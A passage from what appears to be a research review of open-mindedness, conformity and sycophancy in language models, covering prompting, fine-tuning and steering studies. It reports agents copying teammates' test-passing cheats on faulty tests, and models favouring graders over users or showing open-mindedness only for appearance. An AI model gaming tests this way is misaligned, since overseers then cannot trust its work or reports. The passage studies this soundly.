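| Advisers | Independent | Different models (ρ = 0.6) | Copies of one model (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 19% | 49% | 55% |
| 7 | under 1% | 45% | 54% |

If the advisers are copies, the assistant should keep its answer of Rome, however many there are. The correlations will differ on other tasks, but larger models also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

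Polling more models can even reduce accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so dissenting models were sometimes right when the majority was wrong. Using only the best models doesn't fully solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

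### What do models do when they are outnumbered?

In *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a "belief box", a statement in its prompt with a strength from 1 to 5. One agent held the right answer to a factual question at full strength. It debated either one or three copies of the same model that held the same wrong answer. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to be very open-minded.

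Three opponents changed the agent's mind slightly less often than one did. The rate fell from 18.4% to 15.0% for Llama 3.3, from 18.0% to 15.4% for Phi-4, and from 3.2% to 0.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Three copies are hardly better evidence than one, so it was reasonable for the agent not to change its mind more often when it faced three. The models differed more on ethical cases. Going from one opponent to four raised the rate from 35% to 47% for Phi-4 but lowered it from 15% to 8% for Llama 3.3, while GPT-4o-mini almost never changed its mind.

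Larger models are also susceptible to this pressure. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed to a group, mainly when the group's answer was close to the model's own. Ten peers often had no more influence than five.

Who a model's peers are can affect its answer more than how many there are. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models by showing them the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models followed peers with no group label 13.3% of the time. This fell to 4.2% when the prompt put the model in a blue group and its peers in a green one, although the colours meant nothing, and to 6.9% when the peers came from a different model family. Yet models from different families tend to share fewer errors, so their agreement should count for more as evidence,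 not less.

A lone dissenter reduced conformity far more in people than in models. In Solomon Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the models, a correct ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally didn't, the ally raised conformity from 16.7% to 21.4%. Asking the models to reason step by step helped more, cutting conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%.

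### When the group accepts a cheat

Agents can copy each other's actions as well as their answers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass that test, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated.

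Other agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, but accepted cheats also spread among every other OpenAI model Vaid tested. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

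Besides any peer pressure, the agents were responding to what an accepted cheat showed them, which was how to pass the test, and to what it suggested, which was that nobody would enforce the rule. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed its label. Approval made copying more likely, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Many agents still copied without approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

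A good argument against cheating worked better before the group had approved the cheating. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test and reminded it of the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed the cheat without a label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

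## Does instructing a model to be open-minded work?

Prompts that give a model a specific way to test its ideas can work, at least when the model reasons before it answers. Instructions to be open-minded or self-critical have helped less. One made models more likely to give up good and bad positions alike, and another had little effect. These experiments used different models and tasks, so the pattern is plausible but not yet established.

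### Methods that help people

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found that getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This held in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers prompted participants to consider the opposite either by asking them to or by giving them material that made it more noticeable. A likely reason for the difference is that biased people usually think they are already being fair, so an instruction to be fair doesn't change what they do.

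Considering the opposite also reduces anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they happen to have seen. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested value influenced experts less after they had listed arguments against it.

Psychologists have tried two related methods on the 2-4-6 task, in which players discover a rule by testing sets of three numbers. In the standard version, only about 20% of players are right the first time they announce a rule. Ryan Tweney and his co-workers devised a "dual goal" version, in which players look for two rules. DAX is the usual rule, that the numbers increase, and MED covers every other set. Players hear "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a set that breaks the DAX rule is an example of MED and not a mistake. About 60% of players then get the DAX rule right the first time.

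How much this helps depends on which example of MED players see. Gale and Ball found that about 75% of players succeeded when the example was 6-4-2, about 34% when it was 9-8-1, and about 20% when it was 4-4-4. The triple 6-4-2 differs from 2-4-6 only in direction, which is what the rule is about, while 4-4-4 unhelpfully draws attention to whether the numbers are equal.

The other method is to think in opposites. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, taught it to 60 people using shapes. If three shapes that fit a rule all have straight sides, the learner tries three with curved sides. If those also fit, the rule doesn't require straight sides. With numbers, the learner tries odd instead of even, or decreasing instead of increasing. Of the trained people, 78% found the 2-4-6 rule within three attempts, compared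 with 37% of 60 untrained people. On the first attempt, 27 trained people and three untrained people were right.

*Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) tested whether looking closely at the example was enough to produce this result. It added a group that listed the example's properties and built tests from them, without using opposites. Only 38% of that group found the rule, so the opposites seem to have made the difference. However, the other two groups had exactly the same success rates as in 2023, so the second paper may not independently confirm the first.

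### The same methods as prompts

Jhaveri and colleagues turned both methods into prompts for their version of the number game. Their Think-in-Opposites prompt tells the model to pick one feature of the example, propose three numbers with the opposite feature, and test whether they still fit the rule. The Dual-Goal prompt calls the two outcomes DAX and MED and requires the model to state a rule for each, but gives no advice on testing.

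In thinking mode, six models discovered 42% of the rules on average with plain instructions and 56% with the new prompts. The five that answered without thinking did slightly better with one prompt and worse with the other:

| Model | Plain | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 73% | 78% | 78% |
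| Llama-3.3-70B, no thinking | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| Average of six, thinking | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Average of five, no thinking | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The figures for single models are rough because each model played only 80 games per prompt. Gemini, for example, improved by four games. The average gains in thinking mode are much too large to be due to chance, and the models also ran more tests that should fail if their current guess was right. Qwen3-32B's incompatible-to-compatible ratio (I:C) rose from 0.14 to 0.54 with Think-in-Opposites and to 0.77 with Dual-Goal.

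A model without thinking mode has to write its next three numbers immediately, so it can't first choose a feature and work out the opposite. The Dual-Goal prompt may also have confused some models. Before any testing, Qwen3-32B without thinking guessed the rule correctly in 10% of games with this prompt, compared with 22.5% with plain instructions. When that first guess was wrong, it never found the rule.

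Longer thinking can't fully explain why the prompts worked. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 34% to 58% with Dual-Goal while its output grew by only about 1%, and QwQ-32B did better with Think-in-Opposites while writing less. Longer thinking could have helped Qwen3-32B, which wrote about 40% more per turn with either prompt.

The kind of rule mattered a great deal. These are average success rates for the six models in thinking mode:

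| Hidden rule | Plain | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, such as "descending" | 31% | 46% | 45% |
| Odd and even | 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Positive and negative | 14% | 26% | 72% |
| Other properties, such as "all prime" | 65% | 71% | 57% |

The successes in this breakdown add up to slightly fewer than the overall figures, but the differences between rows are large. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the benefits are not concentrated in one kind of rule. That is fair for Think-in-Opposites, but most of Dual-Goal's average gain came from the three rules about positive and negative numbers. Think-in-Opposites helped least with properties such as being prime, perhaps because "prime" has no obvious opposite the way "even" has "odd". In people too, the dual-goal method helped most when it pointed them to the right contrast.

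A prompt can also change how a model tests its ideas without improving its results much. When the researchers listed the possible rules in advance, Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the I:C of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-14B's success rate did not rise and Qwen3-32B's rose by only 2 percentage points. This version of the game was easier, so there was less room to improve.

In the Blicket game, where a model works out which objects turn on a machine, Think-in-Opposites raised average success in thinking mode by 9 points. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 86%. Without thinking mode, the average barely changed, and Qwen3-32B fell from 64% to 56% even though its I:C rose.

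### Telling a model to be open-minded

Bilgin and colleagues tested a more general instruction. They assigned each agent one of five levels of open-mindedness, each described in a sentence. At level 1, the agent dismisses opposing arguments without considering them. At levels 2 and 3, it hesitates to change its stance unless it meets a strong opposing argument. At level 4, it is willing to change its stance when it meets an opposing argument, and at level 5 it accepts the argument and changes its stance. Levels 4 and 5 don't require the argument to be strong, so they leave out the quality of the argument, which matters most in AOT.

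The experiment used 46 cases in professional ethics, such as whether an insurance agent who sells someone a policy has acted in bad faith. Each case came with two opposing arguments, one of which had won an earlier debate. An AI agent received one argument as its own, read the other, and said whether it had changed its stance. Agents instructed to be more open-minded switched more often from the losing side to the winning side, but also from the winning side to the losing side.

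By the standards of AOT, this shows only that the models change their minds more often, though Bilgin and colleagues take it as evidence that models behave open-mindedly when told to. Suppose a new prompt raises the share of agents that accept a better argument from 40% to 80%, and the share that accept a worse one from 20% to 60%. If the two kinds of argument are equally common, the agents make the wrong choice 40% of the time with either prompt. In signal detection terms, the new prompt lowers their threshold for changing their minds, but *d′*, their ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, is still 0.59.

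The agents also took a personality questionnaire that scores five traits, including open-mindedness, from 0 to 100. At level 5, GPT-4o-mini scored 53 on open-mindedness and Phi-4 scored 56, yet GPT-4o-mini changed its stance much less readily. Llama 3.3's score peaked at level 3, although higher levels made agents change their stance more often. A model's self-reported open-mindedness can evidently differ from its behavior, even when the same prompt influences both.

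He and colleagues prompted models to always consider that they might be wrong, to be critical of their prior opinion, and to be "very cautious about reinforcing your existing beliefs". The average Martingale score, which measures drift towards the side a model already favours, was 0.075 without the prompt and 0.072 with it, a difference well within the margin of error.

When models reasoned step by step about forecasts, the prompt lowered their average score from 0.031 to 0.018, but nearly all of that drop came from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the six models had higher scores with the prompt. On contested opinions and paper reviews, the averages barely changed.

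He and colleagues suggest that training has already given models most of what such a prompt could add. The models may also not have known what to do differently. And a model that followed the prompt exactly might have backed away from its views even when it had good reason to become more confident, which would be a bias in the other direction.

Having two copies of a model debate each other is a more structured way to bring in the opposing view. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but for paper reviews they measured more entrenchment with debate than with step-by-step reasoning, with average scores of 0.123 and 0.086 when no special prompt was used. Adding the self-criticism prompt to the debates raised the average to 0.165. Many of the individual debate scores are imprecise, so the prompt may not have caused this increase, but the results give no sign that combining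 the two methods helps.

### Procedures and traits

These results may mean that a prompt should give a model a procedure to follow rather than name a trait. For example, "Test a set with the opposite feature" specifies the next step. "Be open-minded" doesn't specify what to look for or how much to change a view, so a model may just agree more or behave as before.

The evidence that giving a model a specific procedure works better than telling it to be open-minded is suggestive at best. Lord and colleagues compared the two kinds of instruction directly, but only in people. Jhaveri and colleagues compared their procedures only with plain instructions, so nobody knows how their models would have done if told to be open-minded. The kind of test used in Think-in-Opposites also tends to work well in their games. Even in people, procedures don't always help. Gorman and colleagues told players to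 try examples that they expected to be wrong, which helped in a card game and in the dual-goal task but not in the original 2-4-6 task.

The two categories also overlap. "Consider that you might be wrong" is close to "consider the opposite", yet it had little effect on the Martingale score. The highest setting in the belief-box study gives a specific instruction, to accept the argument and change sides, but it is flawed because it decides the outcome before the agent has read the argument. With Think-in-Opposites, the outcome depends on what the test shows. Whether an instruction leaves the outcome open may matter more than whether it describes a trait or a procedure.

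The source of the new evidence may also matter. In the number game, the model gets a reliable answer after every test. A model that considers the opposite of its view on rent control has only the arguments it can generate itself. It may give them too much weight, or too little, as the research agent did when it dismissed a good objection to its own simulated data.

A direct test would give the same models four prompts: plain instructions, a request to be fair and open-minded, a procedure such as considering the opposite, and an equally long procedure that doesn't involve opposites, like the property-listing task Branchini and colleagues gave people. Half of the models' first answers should be right, so that a prompt couldn't appear to work only by making them change their answers more often. Researchers would need about 230 separate problems for each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting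 a rise in success from 42% to 55%.

If procedures do work better, someone still has to choose one that fits the problem. Jhaveri and colleagues had to rewrite Think-in-Opposites for the Blicket game, and they couldn't use Dual-Goal there because a guess about which objects are blickets has no clear opposite. For the question about Rome and New York, a useful instruction would be to look up both latitudes on a map. But a user who knows to ask for that hardly needs the assistant to be open-minded, which is one reason to try training models to choose such checks themselves.

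## Can the disposition be trained into a model?

Training can change how a language model tests its guesses, works out what someone prefers and responds to corrections, and the improvements often carry over to similar tasks. But researchers don't seem to have shown that training one part of actively open-minded thinking improves the others. They also haven't ruled out that some methods teach a model to look open-minded when it is being graded.

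### Learning from better tests

The Think-in-Opposites prompt helped models in the number game, but someone had to write it and include it every time. Jhaveri and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to act as if the prompt were there. A teacher model played 1,600 games with the prompt. At 45 tests per game, this gave 72,000 examples, each with the game so far, the teacher's next test and its reasoning. The researchers then replaced the prompt in these examples with the plain instructions and trained a student model to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and tests. They kept the games the teacher never solved because they wanted to teach the student how to choose tests, not what the rules were.

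The training adjusts the student's internal values, θ, to minimise

*L*(θ) = −average of Σ log *p*θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

where *x* is the game so far with plain instructions, *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the teacher's response, and the sum runs over all its tokens. The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. A token that the student thought 50% likely adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it thought 90% likely adds 0.11. The loss doesn't measure whether a test was any good, so the student learns about testing only by imitating text.

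Training the Qwen3 models on their own prompted games raised their success rate on rules not in those games to about the level they had reached with the prompt. Training the 8B model on the 32B model's prompted games almost tripled its success rate. Scores on a test of school mathematics fell by at most 2%.

The self-taught models also improved at the Blicket game, but they did worse than untrained models given a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for that game.

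Jhaveri and colleagues then tried something less similar, competition mathematics. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, they told it so and let it try again, up to five times. These are the shares of problems solved by the end:

| Model | AIME 2025, original | AIME 2025, trained | BeyondAIME, original | BeyondAIME, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 80% | 52% | 54% |

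Only the 8B model's gains were statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.039 and 0.041). The first p-value is for AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The trained 8B model solved 10 that the original missed, and missed 2 that the original solved. For the 32B model, the counts were 4 and 2.

Guessing can't explain the gains, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Longer reasoning might explain them, since Qwen3-8B wrote almost 60% more per turn in the number game when it had the prompt, and its training examples included that reasoning. Training another copy on equally long reasoning that doesn't use opposites would help show whether the gains come from the length or from the use of opposites. The retries also test only one side of open-mindedness, the willingness to drop a wrong answer. The models were told they were wrong only when they were, so a model that had become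 too ready to drop any challenged answer would not have lost points.

### Learning from an ideal reasoner's guesses

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) trained models on examples of belief updating. In the task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant has five rounds to work out what the user cares about.

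There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly. The program starts by treating all of them as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out the sets of preferences that would have led to a different choice, then bases its next recommendation on the rest.

The researchers fine-tuned three models in two ways, using ten conversations for each simulated user. In one set of conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user went on to choose. In the other, it recommended whatever the ideal program would have recommended, which was often wrong in the early rounds. This is how often each model then picked the user's preferred flight after five rounds:

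| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the ideal program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The ideal program scored 81%, and random choice would score 33%. People who tried the task with some of the same simulated users scored 47%.

Training a model on the ideal program's guesses works better than training it on correct answers, even though the guesses are often wrong. After one round, even the ideal program picks the right flight only 58% of the time, because the user's choices haven't yet revealed enough. A model trained on correct answers therefore has to produce answers that the evidence doesn't support, while the program's guesses always show it what the evidence does support. This fits Baron's view that standards for thinking should apply to what the thinker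 can control and not to luck.

Qiu and colleagues report that the training also helped with recommending hotels and with a web-shopping task with real products, for which an ideal program would be hard to write. In both tasks, the model still has to infer someone's tastes from their choices. Neither task involves arguments, unreliable sources or a view that the model has already defended.

A model could imitate the program's recommendations without tracking anything like a probability. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this inside the fine-tuned Gemma models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*. They used probes to estimate from a model's internal activity what it had inferred about the user. They then blended in the average activity from conversations in which the user clearly preferred something, such as cheap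 flights. If the model relies on what it has inferred, its recommendation should change exactly when the ideal program's would.

The model trained on the program's guesses did this with 77% accuracy and the model trained on correct answers with 52%, where chance is 50%. The probes could also read some information about preferences from the second model, but that model used it less. When the researchers fed the probes' readings into the ideal program's formula, agreement with the ideal recommendation rose from 69% to 78% for the model trained on correct answers, but only from 84% to 86% for the model trained on guesses.

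The first model's mistakes were sensible too. When it disagreed with the ideal program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. So the training seems to have taught the model to infer and use preferences, at least for flights. The intervention worked only when the researchers changed many positions and layers of the network at once, and even then it was far from perfect.

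### Learning when to give way

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on arguments about trivia. Two small models first answered a question separately, then argued for up to four turns. At each turn, the researchers generated several alternative replies. Some tried to persuade by logic, emotion or claims of credibility, while others were more accepting or more resistant. The result was a branching tree of conversations, in which each reply *y* received the score

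*s*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + Σ *s*(*y*′)

Here correct(*y*) is 1 if reply *y* gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers every reply *y*′ directly after *y*. A reply that only says "I disagree" gets no point of its own, but scores 2 if two right answers follow from it.

The researchers then compared alternative replies to the same message. They trained models to make the higher-scoring reply more likely relative to the lower-scoring one, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In some pairs the better reply resisted a wrong answer, and in others it accepted a right one. Resistance was more common, so they discarded some of those pairs to balance the two. They also trained versions on only one kind of pair. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

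| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction | Average of the two | Adopts misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 62% | 58% | 61% |
| Accepting only | 42% | 66% | 54% | 86% |
| Resisting only | 51% | 14% | 32% | 15% |
| Both | 80% | 69% | 75% | 23% |

The last column comes from a separate test in which another model argues for false claims. The version trained to resist does best in that column, but it rejects most valid corrections. It also didn't keep its right answers more often than the original, partly because training sometimes produced a model that refused to answer questions at all.

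Balanced training made the model better at telling good challenges from bad ones, not just more or less willing to change its answers. *d′*, which measures this ability, rose from about 0.4 to 1.3 if every lost right answer counts as giving way. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also got better at both keeping right answers and accepting right corrections. Mistral 7B kept its right answers much more often (53%, up from 25%) but accepted somewhat fewer right corrections (59%, down from 66%).

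It is less clear what the models learned to respond to. The probabilities that the trained Llama 8B gave its current answer and the alternative predicted with about 96% accuracy whether it would change its answer. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference, which is a good sign because confidence is easy to fake. But the analysis didn't measure argument quality, so it can't show whether a better argument made the alternative seem more probable. A model that only compared how plausible the two answers had seemed beforehand would do well on trivia but badly when a user had strong evidence for something surprising.

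Some of the improvement carried over to questions that need several steps of everyday reasoning. When the untrained 70B model discussed these questions with the 8B model, their average final accuracy was 78.5% if the 8B model answered first and 73.2% if the 70B model did. With the trained 70B model, the figures were 77.7% and 78.5%, so the order hardly mattered. As in training, the model had to settle a disagreement with another model about a question with a known answer.

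### Rewards that need no correct answers

Many of the questions where open-mindedness matters most have no answer key, but a model can instead be rewarded for being consistent with itself. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, found that small language models gradually became more consistent when trained on text they had generated.

Atwell and colleagues applied a similar idea to updating, using Llama 3.2 1B. Their first method, BayesSFT, used the 600 answers closest to what Bayes' rule implied from the model's other estimates. They trained the model to give those same answers whether no one, a third person or the user had expressed an opinion. A second method, BayesDPO, made the more consistent of two candidate answers more likely. Both methods significantly reduced the model's departures from Bayes' rule.

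The effect on sycophancy was mixed. Before BayesSFT, hearing that the user, rather than someone else, held a belief would move the model from 50% to 76%. After BayesSFT, it would move the model only to 53%. But other people's opinions, which previously had almost no effect, would now move it from 50% to 66%. When the researchers asked for each probability five times instead of once, the total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion was larger after BayesSFT than before. BayesDPO reduced the total shift whether they asked once or five times.

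*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Dražen Prelec proposed it in 2004 for surveys in which nobody can check the answers. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give each answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted.

In this study the "respondents" were 64 replies from one model to the same true-or-false question, which came with a user's opinion. Each reply earned

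reward = ln(*x* / *y*) + *P*

where *x* is the share of replies that gave the same answer, and *y* is the group's average prediction of that share (a geometric mean). *P* is 0 if the reply's own prediction was exactly right and falls further below 0 the more it was off.

Suppose the user says "false" and every reply predicts that 75% of the group will agree, but only 60% do. Each "true" then scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and each "false" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. *P* is about −0.05 for every reply, so it makes no difference here. Training would make "true" more likely. The hope is that a model expects its replies to follow the user, so that independent answers are surprisingly common. The reward does not depend on which answer is correct, and Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that it would preserve a model's honest mistakes.

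Before training with the new reward, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer to match or react to the user's opinion on 23% of questions. After training, it did so on 4%, and its accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. The reward had little effect on three of the four other small models on the same questions, although all five resisted repeated pressure for longer on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reduced SmolLM3-3B's rate of changed answers from 23% to 1% with about an eightieth of the computation, so the new reward is useful mainly when correct answers are unavailable.

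The explanation for the result is also uncertain. A reward based only on *P*, which doesn't depend on the reply's own answer, worked nearly as well as the full reward. Using only the first part of the reward made the model give the same answer to every question. Because it never changed its answer to suit a user, its sycophancy score fell almost to zero under the training prompt, but its accuracy fell to about 50%. In a run with the full reward, another model, Phi-3, also ended up giving the same answer to every question, and the researchers had to pick an earlier version by hand.

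Every training prompt contained an unsupported opinion, so the model never practised responding to a user who offered good evidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' results suggest that this is risky, because a model that learns only to resist may need separate training to accept corrections.

### Steering a model without retraining it

Developers can also change a model's internal activity while it is running and leave its weights alone. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, did this to counter leading questions. They took pairs of prompts such as "What evidence supports the view that MSG is harmful?" and "What evidence challenges the view that MSG is harmful?" The average difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of prompt gives a direction, *v*. They then changed the activity *h* at a middle layer to

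*h* + α*v*

where α sets how far to push, and in which direction.

No single value of α worked well. Llama 3.1 8B answered between 17% and 38% of questions correctly at individual settings between −3 and 3, although for about 70% of the questions at least one setting produced the right answer. MoLaCE therefore runs the model at several settings and combines the next-token probabilities, giving more weight to settings that match where the prompt lies along *v*. Weighting every setting equally worked much less well.

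The next table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly under all three wordings, one neutral and two leading in opposite directions, before and after steering:

| Test | Phi-3 Mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 21 → 23 | 30 → 59 | 4 → 23 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 34 → 54 | 43 → 49 | 59 → 50 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 36 → 47 | 56 → 79 | 63 → 69 |

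Eight of the nine results improved, some greatly. Steering also helped with neutral questions, raising Mistral's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 64% to 74%, so it must do more than cancel the effect of leading words.

These tests don't show whether a steered model would still respond to good evidence from a user. In the experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, switching off weights that supported sycophancy also made two models accept fewer valid corrections. Steering could have the same side effect. Steering also has to stay on to work, because it leaves the model itself unchanged. That needn't be a problem for a developer who controls the whole assistant, but it makes it harder to say that the model has acquired a disposition.

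### A disposition or a habit?

If a model has acquired a disposition, it should show it in situations unlike its training. By that standard, the evidence is encouraging but thin. Training on the number game helped with another guessing game and, for the smaller model, with retrying mathematics problems. Training on flights helped with hotels and shopping, and training on trivia debates helped with debates about other questions. In most of these cases, the subject changed but the task remained similar.

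A more demanding test is whether training one part of AOT improves the others. If a model learned something general from the number game, it should also get better at judging a study that contradicts its view, or at lowering its confidence by the right amount when an adviser disagrees. There is no particular reason to expect either improvement if it learned only to try opposite examples. Researchers could run this test on models that have already been trained.

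Other work shows that the effects of training can transfer broadly to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior to about zero on a test where it faced fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but didn't improve results on separate audits.

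For open-mindedness, this suggests training a model to help people weigh evidence about their own decisions, along with explanations of why contrary evidence matters. This might generalize better than training on thousands of rounds of one game. But the Claude experiments tested ethical conduct, and nobody seems to have tried the equivalent for AOT. Lindsey (2026) also warns in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

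### How a reward could teach display

A developer who wants an open-minded assistant might ask graders to reward replies that consider objections. The graders can see that a reply discusses objections, but they can't easily see whether the assistant checked anything. If they reward the discussion either way, training favours replies that only list objections as well as replies based on real checking.

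The formula for how training on ratings increases sycophancy also applies here. In a hypothetical model, 20% of replies contain such a paragraph. The model has really checked its answer in half of those replies and in a tenth of the others, so 18% of all replies involve a real check. If the paragraph adds 1 to the reward and the training pressure β is 2, the paragraph will appear in 65% of replies after training. Real checks will double to 36%, because they tend to come with the paragraph, but paragraphs without a real check will more than triple, from 10% of replies to 32%.

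Now suppose that checking makes replies slower or longer, and that this lowers the reward by 1 unit. The paragraph will still spread, to 53% of replies, but real checks will fall from 18% to 7%. The assistant will look much more open-minded while checking its answers less often. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it matters whether a real check earns enough reward to offset the penalty.

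A model might also learn a more general strategy of finding out what graders like and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. If training rewarded a model like this for considering objections, it might consider them only where it expected a grader to approve.

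Rewarding results instead of appearances reduces this risk. In the flight task, only the recommendation is scored, so adding a paragraph about uncertainty doesn't increase the reward. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues likewise scored replies by whether they gave or led to right answers. They still warn that a model may be "paying lip service" to whoever it is talking to, since a changed answer doesn't prove that anything else has changed. Results can also be too narrow a measure. For example, a model that always gives the same answer gets an excellent score for resisting users.

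### Tests that would reveal it

A useful way to test whether a model uses its own objections is to edit them before it finishes its reply. Suppose the model writes that a study supports its view but had only 20 participants. The researcher makes two copies of the reply, changing the objection in one to say that the study had 20,000 participants and in the other to say that its data were fabricated. The model then continues from each copy and gives its confidence. If it gives 80% both times, the objection had no effect on its confidence. If it is much more confident in the first copy than in the second, the model is using what it writes.

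Researchers could also adapt Højmark and colleagues' method by teaching one copy of a model that graders reward changing an answer after criticism, and another that graders reward standing firm. Both copies would also learn that users want accurate answers, and would then face the same sound and unsound challenges. If the first copy accepted 80% of the sound challenges and the second accepted 50%, the 30-point gap would come from what they had learned about graders, since both saw the same evidence.

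Tests should also include cases where looking open-minded is a mistake, such as a pub quiz question, an objection from a user who disputes everything, or an issue on which nearly all the evidence favours one side. A model that has learned only the outward signs of open-mindedness will tend to add searches and caveats in all three, while one that weighs the evidence and the effort of looking further will leave them out.

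Researchers need to repeat the training as well as the test, because the same method can produce quite different models. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ran resistance-only training three times on the 70B model, its accuracy before any challenge averaged 44%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Mytsyk and colleagues trained each of their models only once, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance.

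Developers have to keep these tests out of the training data. If they train a model on edited objections or contrasting graders until it passes, the test will no longer show how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results on the separate audits.

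## Should AI assistants be actively open-minded?

AI assistants probably should be actively open-minded, at least on questions where some answers are better than others. An assistant that mostly supports a user's first idea can leave the user more confident but no closer to the truth. Objections about false balance, wasted time and unwanted arguments apply mainly to poor imitations of open-mindedness. A more serious worry is that someone could manipulate an open-minded assistant, which justifies giving it a few commitments that no argument in a conversation should change.

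Nobody seems to have compared an assistant trained to be actively open-minded with an ordinary one. The closest evidence comes from experiments that varied how agreeable an assistant was, or what evidence it gave people.

### How a one-sided assistant affects its users

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people play a version of the 2-4-6 game with GPT-5.1-Chat. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. People couldn't test sets of their own. In each of three rounds they saw a set, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The first set was always 2, 4, 6, and the assistant supplied the other two. The researchers gave different groups different assistants:

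| What the assistant did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave even sets that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Gave even sets that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Behaved as usual | 5.9% | +5.4 |

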